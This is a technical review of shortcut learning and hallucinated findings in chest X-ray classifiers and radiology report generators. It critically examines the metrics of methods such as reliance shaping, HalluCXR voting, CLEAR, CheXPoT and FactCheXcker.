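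Here ν measures how strongly the pneumothorax score depends on v, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest version, ν is the slope of the score along v, which is w · v for a linear layer with weights w. If v = (1, 0) and w = (3, 1), then ν is 3 and the penalty is 9λ. If w = (0, 4), the penalty is zero, because the drain doesn't affect the score even though the vector still records it. Fel and colleagues call this method reliance shaping.

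With ordinary training, the layer had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. Training the same layer on images with all four groups balanced raised this to 56.0%. Several versions of reliance shaping with the language model's features matched or exceeded 56.0%, especially when the penalty covered several directions instead of one. The paper does not report average accuracy for this experiment, so it is unknown whether accuracy fell for the other groups.

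Even balanced training did poorly, since random guessing would be right about half the time in each group. The results are also imprecise, because each test group has only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. A larger and more varied training set might give different results.

The method also depends partly on drain labels. Fel and colleagues used them to balance the 600 images, so that half of the patients in each diagnosis group had a drain. They also used a validation set with drain labels to choose the strength of the penalty and the number of directions. In the 1,152 training images, all patients with the same diagnosis have the same drain status, so comparing patients within a diagnosis group would not reveal the drain's direction. The language model can name a shortcut without drain labels, but the method still needs some images that do not follow the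 training set's pairing of drain and diagnosis.

### Missing labels, unknown shortcuts and useful correlations

Drain labels are scarce. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) used a set of drain labels for NIH-CXR14 that covered only images with a pneumothorax, so the researchers had to train a detector to label the others. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a detector that found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate, but warns that the detector's labels may contain errors in other collections. Kina and Petersen's detector had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. They kept only the images with its most confident predictions, so their results may not apply to drains that are hard to see.

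A detector can only help with a shortcut that someone already suspects. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that group DRO and similar methods require group information that hospital records often lack. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that comparing patients by recorded characteristics misses problems caused by unrecorded properties of the image.

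One alternative is to group images automatically by the classifier's internal vectors for them and look for groups with many errors. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with a pneumothorax classifier, 17% of the images in the group with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. But on X-rays of bones and joints, the method did not separate images with metal hardware from the rest, even though the classifier's accuracy differed between the two. The method may also miss shortcuts that the vectors do not represent clearly.

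Some correlations should be kept. Jabbour and colleagues note that older people have a higher risk of pneumonia in general, so a classifier that takes age into account may be more accurate in other hospitals too. But information about the drain has little clinical value even where the correlation holds, because the doctor who orders the X-ray usually knows about the drain and wants to know what the lung looks like.

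### From one label to a written report

A classifier that uses a chest drain to predict a pneumothorax resembles a vision-language model that uses a monitor to predict a keyboard. In both cases, the visible object makes the predicted one more likely, training rewards the model for using that association, and the resulting errors are hard to see in average accuracy. The X-ray classifiers learn the association from images and labels, without a language model, so a co-occurrence prior in a vision-language model need not come from text.

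Unlike a classifier, a report generator predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, so a falsely reported chest drain may make the word "pneumothorax" more likely. The word can also appear in "no pneumothorax" or "the pneumothorax has resolved", so its probability is not the probability of the finding. Recalibrating the generator would first require a single score for the finding, which it does not directly provide. A report can also omit a finding, whereas a classifier always gives it a probability.

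The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of labels. One finding and one companion give four groups, but all combinations of CheXpert's 14 labels would give 2¹⁴, or 16,384. Most would contain few patients or none, so researchers would have to limit group DRO and balanced retraining to a few pairs they already suspect. Subgroup testing is easier to apply to report generators, because researchers can compare the labels CheXbert assigns to reports generated for patients with and without a drain.

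## Tests of false findings in generated radiology reports

A report generator may invent a pleural effusion for at least three reasons. Effusions are common in training reports, so the model may report one whenever the image is unclear. It may report one because the image shows something that often accompanies an effusion, such as an enlarged heart. Or it may repeat a stock phrase like "the effusion is unchanged", which radiologists write when they have an earlier scan to compare. Only the second reason involves a co-occurrence prior, like the one that leads a captioning model to invent a keyboard when the image shows a monitor.

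The three lead to different expectations:

| Test | Frequency | Co-occurrence | Stock phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare X-rays with and without an enlarged heart, none with an effusion | similar rates of false effusions | more false effusions with an enlarged heart | similar rates |
| Compare common and rare findings that are equally easy to see | more false reports of the common ones | depends on what else is visible | depends on the usual wording |
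| Remove the phrase from the training reports but keep the finding | little change | little change | fewer false statements |

### Six models and 856 chest X-rays

The broadest test so far, *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026), measures how often models are wrong on 856 frontal chest X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR. Of these images, 153 were normal, 212 had one finding, 241 had two or three, and 250 had four or more. Each of six models received three requests per image: to describe all visible findings, to answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and to give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that might explain the image). This produced 15,408 answers.

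Five of the six models write free text, while BiomedCLIP only compares the image with a list of labels. None was built specifically to write chest X-ray reports, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

A program searched the answers for 12 of the CheXpert findings, accounting for negation, and compared the result with the labels of the radiologist's report. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it reported an absent finding or left out a present one, so the hallucination rates include omissions. Google's Gemini then judged the answers of every model except GPT-5.1, sorted the errors into eight types, such as fabrication, omission and wrong location, and rated their severity from 1 to 3.

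Two co-authors with training in clinical informatics labelled 250 answers by hand to validate both methods. The program reached an F1 score of 0.959. Gemini reached 0.907 on 210 of the answers, but a judge that called every answer hallucinated would have scored 0.901. Of those 210 answers, the co-authors found no error in 38, and Gemini flagged 34 of these. The severity ratings, which come from Gemini, are therefore much less reliable than the program's counts.

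The table gives the program's results, as the percentage of answers with at least one error. The last column covers all three requests.

| Model | Description | Yes-or-no question | Differential diagnosis | Normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1 | 27.6 | 79.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7 | 20.8 | 97.2 | 89.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9 | 29.8 | 96.5 | 54.0 |
| InternVL2 | 97.2 | 33.9 | 98.6 | 70.8 |
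| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7 | 20.9 | 98.8 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2 | 65.0 | 98.8 | 43.4 |

Across all requests, the rates ranged from 61.9% for BiomedCLIP to 82.3% for Qwen2-VL. The description column, which is closest to report writing, has high rates partly because a single error among 12 findings is enough to count. The third request practically asks for speculation, so an answer that lists pneumonia as a possibility is not necessarily a claim that the image shows it.

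The low rates for yes-or-no questions are misleading too. The correct answer was "yes" 79% of the time, so a model that always said "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time, about as often as Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT were. With present and absent findings weighted equally, Gemini 3 Flash was right 52.7% of the time, LLaVA-NeXT 50.0%, and GPT-5.1 74.2%.

### Normal images, common findings and long answers

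Wang and Li report that errors on normal X-rays were the most likely to be severe. Gemini rated 51.9% of the errors on normal images as severe, compared with 27% to 44% of those on images with findings. But the share of all answers that contained a severe error was highest for normal images in only one model, Gemini 3 Flash.

The method also partly determines the result. The severity scale uses a pneumothorax falsely reported on a normal image as its example of a severe error. For BiomedCLIP, Gemini found severe errors in 32.8% of the answers about normal images, although the program found errors of any kind in only 7.6%. BiomedCLIP can only list labels, which the program should detect easily, so most of these severe errors were probably false alarms.

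The false findings on normal images still help to separate the explanations. A normal image contains no abnormality that could suggest an effusion, so co-occurrence between visible findings cannot explain the first false finding in an answer. Co-occurrence could explain later ones, because the model also responds to the findings it has already written. Wang and Li suggest that the cause is too many abnormal reports in the training data, but they did not test this. The request for a differential diagnosis probably also contributed.

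The models most often invented lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and cardiomegaly (24.1%), which were also the most common findings in the test images. They most often missed an enlarged cardiomediastinum (79.8%), fractures (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%), which were all rare. A prior based on frequency would produce this pattern, because a model would need stronger visual evidence to report a finding with low prior odds. But Wang and Li did not compare the errors with counts from the models' training data. The pattern may also reflect how the findings look, since "lung opacity" covers many different appearances, while a fracture or a small pneumothorax is hard to see.

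An earlier result seems to conflict with this. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) trained a report generator, RadTex, on MIMIC-CXR. Its precision was higher for findings more frequent in the training data, so its reports of rare findings were more often false.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a model detects 70% of cases of any finding and falsely reports it in 10% of the images without it. If 30 of 100 patients have the finding, the model makes 21 true reports and 7 false ones, a precision of 75%. If 3 of 100 have it, the model makes about 2 true reports and 10 false ones, a precision of 18%. Precision rises with frequency even in a model with no bias towards common findings. To test for such a bias, a researcher has to compare how often the model falsely reports common and rare findings in images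 without them, using findings that are equally visible.

Longer answers contained more errors. In *HalluCXR*, answers with an error averaged 1,297 characters, and answers without one averaged 402. Length alone predicted errors with an AUC of 0.782 over all models and 0.908 for InternVL2. However, much of this link between length and errors comes from the mix of requests, since answers to yes-or-no questions were short and more often correct. Among descriptions alone, the AUC was only 0.645. Wang and Li propose having a person review answers longer than 745 characters, but descriptions from the five text-writing models averaged between 1,229 and 2,084 characters, so this rule would flag most of them.

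### Voting among six models

Wang and Li then had the six models vote on each finding. The table shows the results of several voting rules, in percent. "Invented" is the share of absent findings that the group reported, and "omitted" is the share of real findings that it missed.

| The group reports a finding if | Invented | Omitted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| any model reports it | 32.9 | 12.4 | 29.3 |
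| at least two do | 14.9 | 30.0 | 42.3 |
| at least three do | 5.4 | 53.0 | 57.6 |
| at least four do | 0.8 | 72.7 | 84.6 |
| a vote weighted by how well each model's stated confidence matches its accuracy passes | 9.9 | 35.8 | 50.1 |
| a vote weighted by each model's record on that finding passes | 5.0 | 51.9 | 59.9 |

The best-known result, an 84.8% reduction in fabrication, compares the last row with the first. The first rule includes the false findings of all six models, so it produces at least as many as any one of them. A comparison with the best single model would better measure the benefit of voting. The last rule also omits more than half of the real findings, and 40% of the findings it reports are still false.

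A stricter threshold alone would produce the same reduction, according to the normal-curve calculation used earlier for Obliviate. If the first rule were made strict enough to omit 51.9% of real findings, it would falsely report about 5.0% of absent ones, the same figure as in the last row. Voting works best when models make different mistakes, but these models often erred on the same answers. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.46 and reached 0.82. Wang and Li recommend the vote only as a filter before a radiologist reads the image.

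### References to scans the model has never seen

The clearest evidence about where false statements come from concerns comparisons with earlier scans. Radiologists usually compare an X-ray with the patient's previous ones, so their reports often contain stock words such as "unchanged" or "new". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains how models trained on these reports without the earlier scans learn to write the comparisons anyway.

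Quigley and colleagues used a program to search RadTex's reports for references to earlier studies. It found them in 43.0% of the reports, although the model had seen only the current image. They then deleted sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the model, which reduced the references by 99.8%. Because the training method stayed the same, this is good evidence that these sentences in the training reports caused the errors.

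The deletion also lowered the F1 score for findings in the generated reports by 4.0%, probably because a deleted sentence such as "the effusion has grown since the prior exam" also records a finding. Quigley and colleagues suggest that rewriting these sentences would lose less information than deleting them.

The 99.8% figure probably overstates the success, since the same search program chose the sentences to delete and counted the references that remained. It searched for words containing "prior" or "compar". In a sample report from the final model, the outline of the central chest is "stable in appearance" and a pleural effusion is "residual". Both descriptions imply an earlier scan, but the search would miss them.

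### Phrases that survive when the image changes

*RadFlag* (2024) reports that even strong report generators can hallucinate in about 40% of their sentences. Its detector flags low-confidence findings. On MedVersa, a strong report generator at the time, it caught 28% of the hallucinated sentences, and 73% of the sentences it flagged were hallucinated. The reports it accepted still contained 1.9 hallucinations on average. The model therefore seems to repeat many false findings confidently, as we would expect if they came from a strong prior or a stock phrase.

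*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests for false findings by changing the image. It defines a visually irrelevant hallucination as a statement that the image could confirm or refute but does not support. This includes false reassurance, such as "no pleural effusion" when there is one, but not omissions.

The detector CLEAR splits a report into short phrases, and another model marks the part of the X-ray each phrase is about. CLEAR then blurs that part and has the report generator describe the altered image. It estimates the risk that the phrase is false, mainly from whether the phrase appears again in the new description and how much worse it fits the blurred image. If "small left effusion" still appears when the lower left lung is blurred, the statement may not have come from that part of the image.

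On MIMIC-CXR reports by four models, CLEAR's AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.80, which was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best earlier method for each model. Stock phrases about normal or absent findings were involved in 80% of its false alarms and 87% of the hallucinations it missed. A correct "no pneumothorax" also still appears when the image is blurred, so a phrase's persistence alone is weak evidence of an error.

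The results don't show that blurring the right area matters much. The AUC hardly changed when Zou and colleagues used a much weaker blur, a mask or random noise. CLEAR also uses features of the wording, such as whether a phrase affirms or denies a finding, and some of its success may come from these. Blurring an unrelated area of the same size would be a useful control.

The labels are uncertain too, because two language models assigned them by comparing each answer with a reference. In one published example, "bilateral pleural effusion" is labeled a hallucination although the radiologist's report mentions minimal effusions on both sides. Clinicians reviewed the labels for a separate test, which used 100 pairs of true and slightly altered phrases. In that test, CLEAR's AUC was 0.80 for phrases from reports, compared with 0.77 for *RadFlag*'s method.

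Zou and colleagues state that their method doesn't establish what caused a phrase. CLEAR blurs the area of the reported finding but not the findings that often occur with it. If the report still includes a false effusion after blurring, the cause could be how common effusions are, an enlarged heart elsewhere in the image, or stock phrasing. Blurring the accompanying findings instead would test whether co-occurrence is the cause.

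### Findings that occur together

The study that comes closest to manipulating co-occurrence, *Rethinking Radiology Report Generation via Causal Inspired Counterfactual Augmentation* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2023), changes the training data. Song and colleagues counted pairs of findings in MIMIC-CXR and found an effusion in 46.3% of the cases with a pneumothorax and 15.9% of those without. They write that a patient with an effusion is more likely than not to have a pneumothorax, but by their own counts only about 10% of patients with an effusion do.

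They altered the training examples in two ways. Masking removes the image features most closely linked to one finding, together with the sentence about it, so that the other findings appear without it. Shuffling reorders the sentences in a report, so that the model cannot rely on one statement usually following another. The table gives precision and recall, in percent, for three of the five models they tested.

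| Model | Original training | Masking | Shuffling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 23.0 / 40.7 | 24.9 / 43.3 | 23.4 / 42.0 | 25.3 / 43.5 |
| R2Gen | 30.2 / 46.4 | 30.6 / 46.7 | 32.4 / 47.5 | 33.1 / 47.9 |
| R2GenCMN | 28.2 / 45.1 | 30.2 / 46.9 | 28.8 / 46.0 | 30.6 / 47.1 |

With both changes, precision and recall rose in all five models, so the models did not simply report fewer findings. But the gains are small, and some may come from extra training. The models were trained on the altered data for ten rounds after the original twenty, and the models in the second column seem not to have received those extra rounds. On X-rays from another collection, recall rose from 50.9% to 54.9%, but precision rose only from 53.0% to 53.5%. Findings may occur together in different proportions there, so a weaker co-occurrence prior should have reduced false findings more clearly.

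Song and colleagues call co-occurrence a confounder, but their causal graph has much the same problem as the one in Causal-HalBench. They do alter the training inputs, which justifies part of their causal claim. But their masking is imprecise because the model divides each X-ray into only 49 positions and findings overlap, so hiding an effusion may also hide other findings. They also don't compare false effusions in patients with and without a pneumothorax, a comparison that would show whether the association between the two had weakened.

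A direct test would use the chest drain that misleads X-ray classifiers. Researchers could take X-rays of patients who have a drain for fluid but no pneumothorax, erase the drain from the images, and compare how often a generator reports a pneumothorax before and after. Erasing a heart-monitor lead instead would control for traces left by editing. Starting the report with "A chest drain is in place" without changing the image would measure the influence of the words. No such study of a medical vision-language model is known.

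The result is hard to predict, because a drain could also lead a generator to write that there is no pneumothorax. After inserting a tube, doctors often order an X-ray to check for complications, and radiologists usually report that there are none. In an example from Song and colleagues, the unaltered model wrote that the patient had received a feeding tube, followed by "no evidence of complications notably no pneumothorax". It left out the enlarged heart and the fluid in the lungs. A stock phrase that follows a device could lead to an omission instead of a false finding.

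### Causal report generators

Other researchers build the causal correction into the model. *Cross-Modal Causal Intervention for Medical Report Generation* (2023) describes VLCI, a generator that uses front-door adjustment. This method estimates the effect of one variable on another through a mediator, which is an intermediate variable, when something unmeasured influences both. In general form, it is

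P(report | do(image)) = Σₘ P(m | image) × Σᵢ P(report | m, i) × P(i)

where m runs over the values of the mediator and i over images. The formula gives the causal effect only if the mediator carries the whole influence of the image on the report and shares no hidden causes with the image or, once the image is fixed, with the report.

VLCI learns two mediators, one for visual and one for linguistic features. According to *CausalVLR* (2023), which describes a software toolbox that includes VLCI, the first separates the features of different image regions, and the second removes spurious correlations that arise when the model combines image and text. *CausalVLR* describes the correction as implicit.

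The intervention is therefore a calculation inside the network and doesn't change any drain or effusion. The toolbox cites high scores for the generated reports, but these don't show that the learned mediators meet the formula's conditions. The word "causal" describes the design of VLCI better than it describes any demonstrated effect.

### RaVL and the metal clips

*RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) searches automatically for shortcuts in models like CLIP, which label images but do not write reports. It cuts images into regions, groups similar ones, and looks for groups whose presence leads the model to the wrong label. In a second round of training, it matches the correct label to the other regions and penalises similarity between the label and the suspected shortcut.

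For most of their tests, Varma and colleagues added the shortcuts to the training data themselves. For example, they trained models on pictures of handwritten digits in which a red rectangle usually accompanied one digit. They kept 654 models that had learned the intended shortcut. Because they knew which shortcut each model had learned, they could check whether RaVL found it.

RaVL's remedy was tested on models trained on everyday photographs with planted shortcuts. Where RaVL had identified the shortcut most accurately, average worst-group accuracy was 31.0% after ordinary training, 37.7% with the best competing method and 40.8% with RaVL. The published 8.2% improvement is relative to the competing method's accuracy, a difference of 3.1 percentage points. Average accuracy also rose, from 64.6% with ordinary training to 70.2% with RaVL, so improving the worst group did not make the others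 worse.

The evidence from X-rays is more limited. RaVL found that PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, recognised an enlarged heart 15.3 percentage points more often when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible. This is only a correlation, because Varma and colleagues did not edit the clips out, and patients X-rayed with clips may differ in other ways. They also report no test of the remedy on X-rays.

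### MedCausalX

*When Models Learn to Ask Why* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents MedCausalX, a model that writes a first analysis of an image, then checks and corrects it before answering. On average over four sets of medical questions, 36.4% of the items MedCausalX mentioned were in neither the image nor the reference answer, compared with 47.1% for a rival model, MedVLM-R1. The paper describes this difference as a reduction in hallucination, although the figures don't compare one model before and after correction. Qwen2.5-VL, the general model on which MedCausalX builds, scored 65.0%.

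The paper also tests X-ray reports, but only for similarity to the reference text and accuracy in locating the findings. MedCausalX scored 37.2 for word overlap, compared with 33.2 for the best competing model. Lin and colleagues used the same measures when they removed parts of the training one at a time, so it is unclear which part reduced hallucination in the question-answering tests.

The training examples pair a flawed analysis with a correct one. To create the flaws, Lin and colleagues shifted or resized the box that marks a body part, or replaced the name of the abnormality inside it. They call these changes proxies for interventions, but they are weak proxies. The area shared by a shifted box and the original had to be more than 70% of their combined area, so the shifted box usually marked much the same anatomy. Swapping a label teaches the model to correct a wrong name, which may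 well reduce errors. But the X-ray stays the same, so these examples don't teach the model what an image looks like when a drain is present and a pneumothorax is not.

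## Benchmark tests of post-hoc correction

Post-hoc correction leaves the report generator unchanged and edits its reports. In most methods, a program splits the report into separate claims, such as "there is a pleural effusion", and a verifier compares each claim with the image. A language model then deletes or rewrites the claims that the verifier rejects. The generator needs no retraining, so the approach takes little compute and works with commercial models whose weights are secret.

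Suppose the verifier keeps a share a of the correct mentions and a share b of the false ones. If the original reports contain C correct and F false mentions, deleting the rest gives

- new precision = a × C / (a × C + b × F)
- new recall = a × old recall

If a set of reports contains 50 correct and 50 false mentions, a verifier that keeps 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the false ones leaves 45 correct and 15 false. Precision rises from 50% to 75%, and recall falls by a tenth. Deletion cannot raise recall, so if recall rises, the correction must have added correct mentions to the reports.

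### Forerunners for ordinary photographs

Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the CoScore, also built LURE, a caption corrector. They had GPT-3.5 corrupt accurate captions of 5,000 images by inserting objects that would plausibly accompany the real ones. They also substituted a placeholder for objects that the captioning model was unsure about or that came late in the caption. They then fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 to recover the accurate caption from the image and the corrupted version. To correct a new caption, LURE substitutes placeholders for objects by the same criteria, and the fine-tuned model fills or removes them.

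LURE reduced the share of captions with a hallucination from 54.0% to 27.1% for LLaVA, from 71.2% to 18.8% for mPLUG-Owl and from 26.8% to 19.7% for MiniGPT-4. These CHAIR scores don't show how many real objects LURE removed. When people compared five versions of LLaVA's captions, they gave LURE's an average rank of 1.83 and the originals 4.62, where 1 is best.

Training against companion objects explains only part of the improvement. When training left out the inserted companions, 22.6% of MiniGPT-4's corrected captions contained a hallucination, compared with 19.7% when it included them. The share of object mentions that were false was 4.9% in both cases.

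LURE helped MiniGPT-4 least, perhaps because MiniGPT-4 had the fewest hallucinations before correction. The corrector was also a version of the same model and may have made similar mistakes, but correctors built on two other models did slightly worse on the same captions.

Pelican, a 2024 method, is closer to the medical systems. It breaks a claim into parts and has a language model write a short program that checks them with computer vision tools. *CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) adapted this approach to chest X-rays.

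### The four steps of CheXPoT

CheXPoT first splits the report into claims. RadGraph, a program for radiology text, extracts the findings and body parts, and a small language model turns them into statements such as "a pleural effusion exists" or "the chest tube is on the right".

The second step builds a table of what the image shows. A DenseNet-121 classifier estimates a probability for each of the 14 CheXpert labels, and a threshold turns each probability into "present" or "absent". Guo and colleagues trained this classifier on part of CheXpert Plus, a release of the CheXpert images with their full reports, and chose the threshold for each label that gave the best F1. The table also gives a point in the image for each label, found with Grad-CAM, a method for locating the areas that most influenced a classifier.

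Next, GPT-4.1 writes code that looks up each claim in the table. It receives the table's layout but not its contents, so it can't fit the code to an expected answer. Finally, another language model receives the original report and the results of the lookups, and corrects the report where they disagree. The whole process took about nine seconds and cost less than a cent per report.

A worked example in the paper shows how the code loses information. The report mentions a surgical device, a right-sided chest tube, a prominent pleural effusion and no pneumothorax. The code treats the surgical device as a support device, which the table lists as absent. It skips every question about the chest tube because "chest tube" is not one of the 14 labels. The model that rewrites the report therefore receives an answer that there is no device, but no answer about the tube. The code also skips the question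 of whether the effusion is prominent.

The report describes the heart's outline as unremarkable, and the code marks this as false because the table lists an enlarged cardiomediastinum. Correcting such a statement can add an abnormality to the report. The Grad-CAM points look unreliable because eight of the 14 labels, including an enlarged heart and a fracture, share a single point that seems to lie near a corner of the image. The example code does not use these points.

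Guo and colleagues checked whether 14 labels are enough. In 4,145 reports generated by MedGemma-4B, they found only 56 mentions of conditions outside the labels, 48 of chronic lung disease and eight of scoliosis. But the count excludes details such as the side or size of a finding, which the labels also don't cover.

### CheXPoT's results, label by label

On 4,145 test images, CheXPoT raised the precision of MedGemma-4B's reports from 19.2% to 46.8% and their recall from 28.5% to 52.4%. These are micro-averages, which pool the mentions of all 14 labels, so frequent labels count most. "No Finding" makes up 3,210 of the 5,852 positive labels in the test set.

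The table separates the labels. The counts are arithmetic from the published precision, recall and number of cases, so they are approximate.

| Label | Cases | False mentions, before → after | Correct mentions, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 101 | 344 → 28 | 32 → 15 |
| Pleural Effusion | 444 | 917 → 164 | 196 → 99 |
| Cardiomegaly | 188 | 720 → 218 | 100 → 66 |
| Lung Opacity | 578 | 1,344 → 351 | 250 → 196 |
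| Edema | 241 | 369 → 59 | 47 → 29 |
| Support Devices | 630 | 2,313 → 1,862 | 546 → 483 |
| All labels except No Finding | 2,642 | 6,900 → 3,100 | 1,202 → 907 |
| No Finding | 3,210 | 105 → 351 | 465 → 2,157 |

CheXPoT removed about 316 false mentions of pneumothorax, but it also reduced the number of correct mentions from 32 to 15, out of 101 patients with a pneumothorax. Across the 13 labels other than "No Finding", the reports lost about 295 correct mentions.

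The whole rise in recall comes from "No Finding", which gained about 1,690 correct mentions. Many of MedGemma's reports described abnormalities in normal X-rays, and removing these descriptions is an improvement. But among the 935 images without the "No Finding" label, the number of reports that wrongly implied a normal X-ray also rose, from about 105 (11%) to 351 (38%).

The micro-average hides this tradeoff. A program that replaced every report with a statement that the X-ray was normal would have a precision of 77%, a recall of 55% and an F1 of 64%, compared with CheXPoT's F1 of 49.4%.

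Guo and colleagues also corrected reports by MAIRA-2, a radiology model, and LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA. The last two columns of this table are again calculated from the published figures. All values are percentages.

| Generator | Precision, all labels | Recall, all labels | Precision without No Finding | Recall without No Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 19.2 → 46.8 | 28.5 → 52.4 | 15 → 22 | 45 → 34 |
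| MAIRA-2 | 15.6 → 42.1 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 13 → 22 | 56 → 38 |
| LLaVA-Med | 4.5 → 17.7 | 10.6 → 21.5 | 4 → 8 | 23 → 19 |

Without "No Finding", precision improves and recall falls for all three generators. More than three quarters of the remaining mentions are false.

The paper states that no label had a statistically significant fall in precision or F1 for MedGemma, but this statement does not cover recall. Recall for pneumothorax fell from 31.7% to 14.9%, a drop too large to be due to chance, and the paper's unweighted average recall across labels fell from 23.8% to 20.9%. For LLaVA-Med, Guo and colleagues report significant falls in recall for pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax and pleural effusion.

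CheXPoT's verifier adds information about the image and does more than make the reports cautious. By the normal-curve calculation used earlier for Obliviate, a stricter threshold alone that left the same 15 correct mentions of pneumothorax would have left about 107 false ones, whereas CheXPoT left 28. For pleural effusion, the same calculation gives about 360 false mentions, compared with the actual 164. Different verifier thresholds might lose fewer correct findings.

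The test labels may also be unreliable. CheXbert assigned them from the Findings section of each radiologist's report and labeled 77% of the images "No Finding", which seems high for hospital X-rays. Some reports may have had a short or empty Findings section and described the abnormality elsewhere. If so, some of the mentions counted as false were correct. The verifier was trained on labels made in the same way, so it could have learned to reproduce these gaps, which would have raised its test score.

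### Errors that the generator and the verifier share

A verifier helps most when its errors are unrelated to the generator's. CheXPoT's verifier has the same architecture as the classifier in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found signs of the drain shortcut. It was also trained on CheXpert images, on which other classifiers have shown the same gap. Guo and colleagues did not test whether their verifier relies on drains.

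An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a shared shortcut. Suppose 1,000 patients have no pneumothorax, and 100 of them have a drain to remove fluid. The generator falsely reports a pneumothorax in 60 of these 100 patients and in 40 of the other 900. When asked about all 1,000 images, the verifier makes mistakes at the same rate as the generator in each group.

| Patients | Generator's false reports | Share the verifier confirms | False reports left |
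|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a drain | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| 900 without a drain | 40 | 4.4% | 2 |

The verifier is wrong for 10% of patients overall, so if its errors were independent of the generator's, about 10 of the 100 false reports would remain. Because the verifier and generator share a shortcut, 38 remain. Even a verifier that was perfect for patients without a drain would leave 36. A second verifier with the same shortcut would leave 22, whereas two verifiers with independent errors would leave one.

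If both models have an error rate q and their errors have a correlation φ, the share of false reports that survives is q + φ × (1 − q). With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.46, the average across pairs of models in *HalluCXR*, about half would survive.

The same shortcut would also delete correct findings, because a verifier that relies on a visible drain would reject a true report of an untreated pneumothorax. CheXPoT had a net loss of 17 correct reports of pneumothorax, and knowing how many of those patients had a drain would help show whether the shortcut contributed.

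Results from another corrector suggest that shared errors matter in practice. *FactCheXcker* (Heiman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checks what reports say about endotracheal tubes, the breathing tubes placed in the windpipe. A language model turns the report's statement about the tube into a measurement question and writes code that uses image tools to answer it. One of these tools, a ResNet-50 classifier, detects whether a tube is present. On its own, the classifier found 99% of the tubes, but only 57% of the tubes it reported were real.

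Heiman and colleagues applied the system to reports by 11 generators on MIMIC-CXR. It edited only reports that mentioned a tube, and recall stayed the same to two decimal places. The change in precision therefore reveals what share of the false mentions survived:

share surviving = (1 / new precision − 1) ÷ (1 / old precision − 1)

The table gives this share for seven of the generators.

| Generator | Precision for tubes, before → after | False mentions that survived |
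|---|---|---|
| LLM-CXR | 8% → 58% | 6% |
| GPT-4V | 20% → 58% | 18% |
| VLCI | 25% → 54% | 28% |
| RGRG | 50% → 60% | 67% |
| MedVersa | 73% → 80% | 68% |
| MAIRA-2 | 63% → 68% | 80% |
| RaDialog | 67% → 69% | 91% |

The classifier wrongly detects a tube in about 6% of images without one. If its errors were independent of the report generator's, about 6% of the false mentions should survive correction. About that share survived for LLM-CXR, which mentioned tubes no more accurately than chance. For the better generators, most of the false mentions survived, probably because these generators make mistakes on images that also mislead the classifier, such as those where another tube looks similar. Radiologists in Heiman and colleagues' study found that mistaking one tube for another caused 12 of the 20 failures they reviewed.

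Errors in the reference reports could produce the same pattern. If a radiologist didn't mention a visible tube, the generator and the classifier would both be right, but the test would count them as wrong. Reviewing the surviving mentions by hand would separate the two explanations.

FactCheXcker did better at correcting measurements. The average error in the distance from the tip of the tube to the point where the windpipe divides fell from 1.93 cm to 0.82 cm. The paper reports this as a 135% improvement because it divides the reduction by the new error. Relative to the original error, the reduction is 58%.

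Tubes should sit 3 to 7 cm above that point, so an error of 2 cm can matter. Here the system replaces a number instead of deleting a claim, and the new number comes from a network with an average error of 0.94 cm in its own test. The correction increased the error for one generator, RadFM, from 0.65 cm to 1.04 cm, though RadFM correctly mentioned very few tubes.

### Using the generator to check itself

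Some methods check for claims that the generator does not make consistently. *RadFlag* has the generator write ten more reports on the same image at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random. GPT-4 then counts how many of these reports support each sentence of the original. For the generator MedVersa, *RadFlag* flags a sentence if fewer than six do.

A generator that consistently adds an effusion when the image shows an enlarged heart will add it in most of the ten reports, so this check can't detect the error. The results by type of finding fit this limitation. *RadFlag* caught 54 of 141 false sentences about tubes and other devices, but only nine of 72 about the pleura, a category that includes effusions and pneumothorax. It also flagged seven correct sentences about the pleura.

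Deleting all the flagged sentences had little effect. The share of medical terms in MedVersa's reports that also appeared in the radiologist's report rose from 37.9% to 39.5%, while the share of the radiologist's terms that appeared in MedVersa's reports fell from 27.5% to 25.6%.

Semantic entropy uses the same idea. It groups repeated answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p × log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. A confident hallucination has an entropy near zero too.

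ReXTrust, another detector, scores individual findings in a report. Guo and colleagues point out that such scores can rank suspect findings but do not by themselves correct the report.

*Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (Zhou, Zou et al., 2026) presents CoEV, a method that blacks out the area of the image a claim refers to, then asks the model again to see whether the claim persists. CLEAR uses a similar test but blurs the area instead.

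A black patch may give clues to what it covers, as in POPEv2, and a model can still make a correct claim after the patch is applied because part of the finding lies outside it. CoEV counts such a claim as a hallucination.

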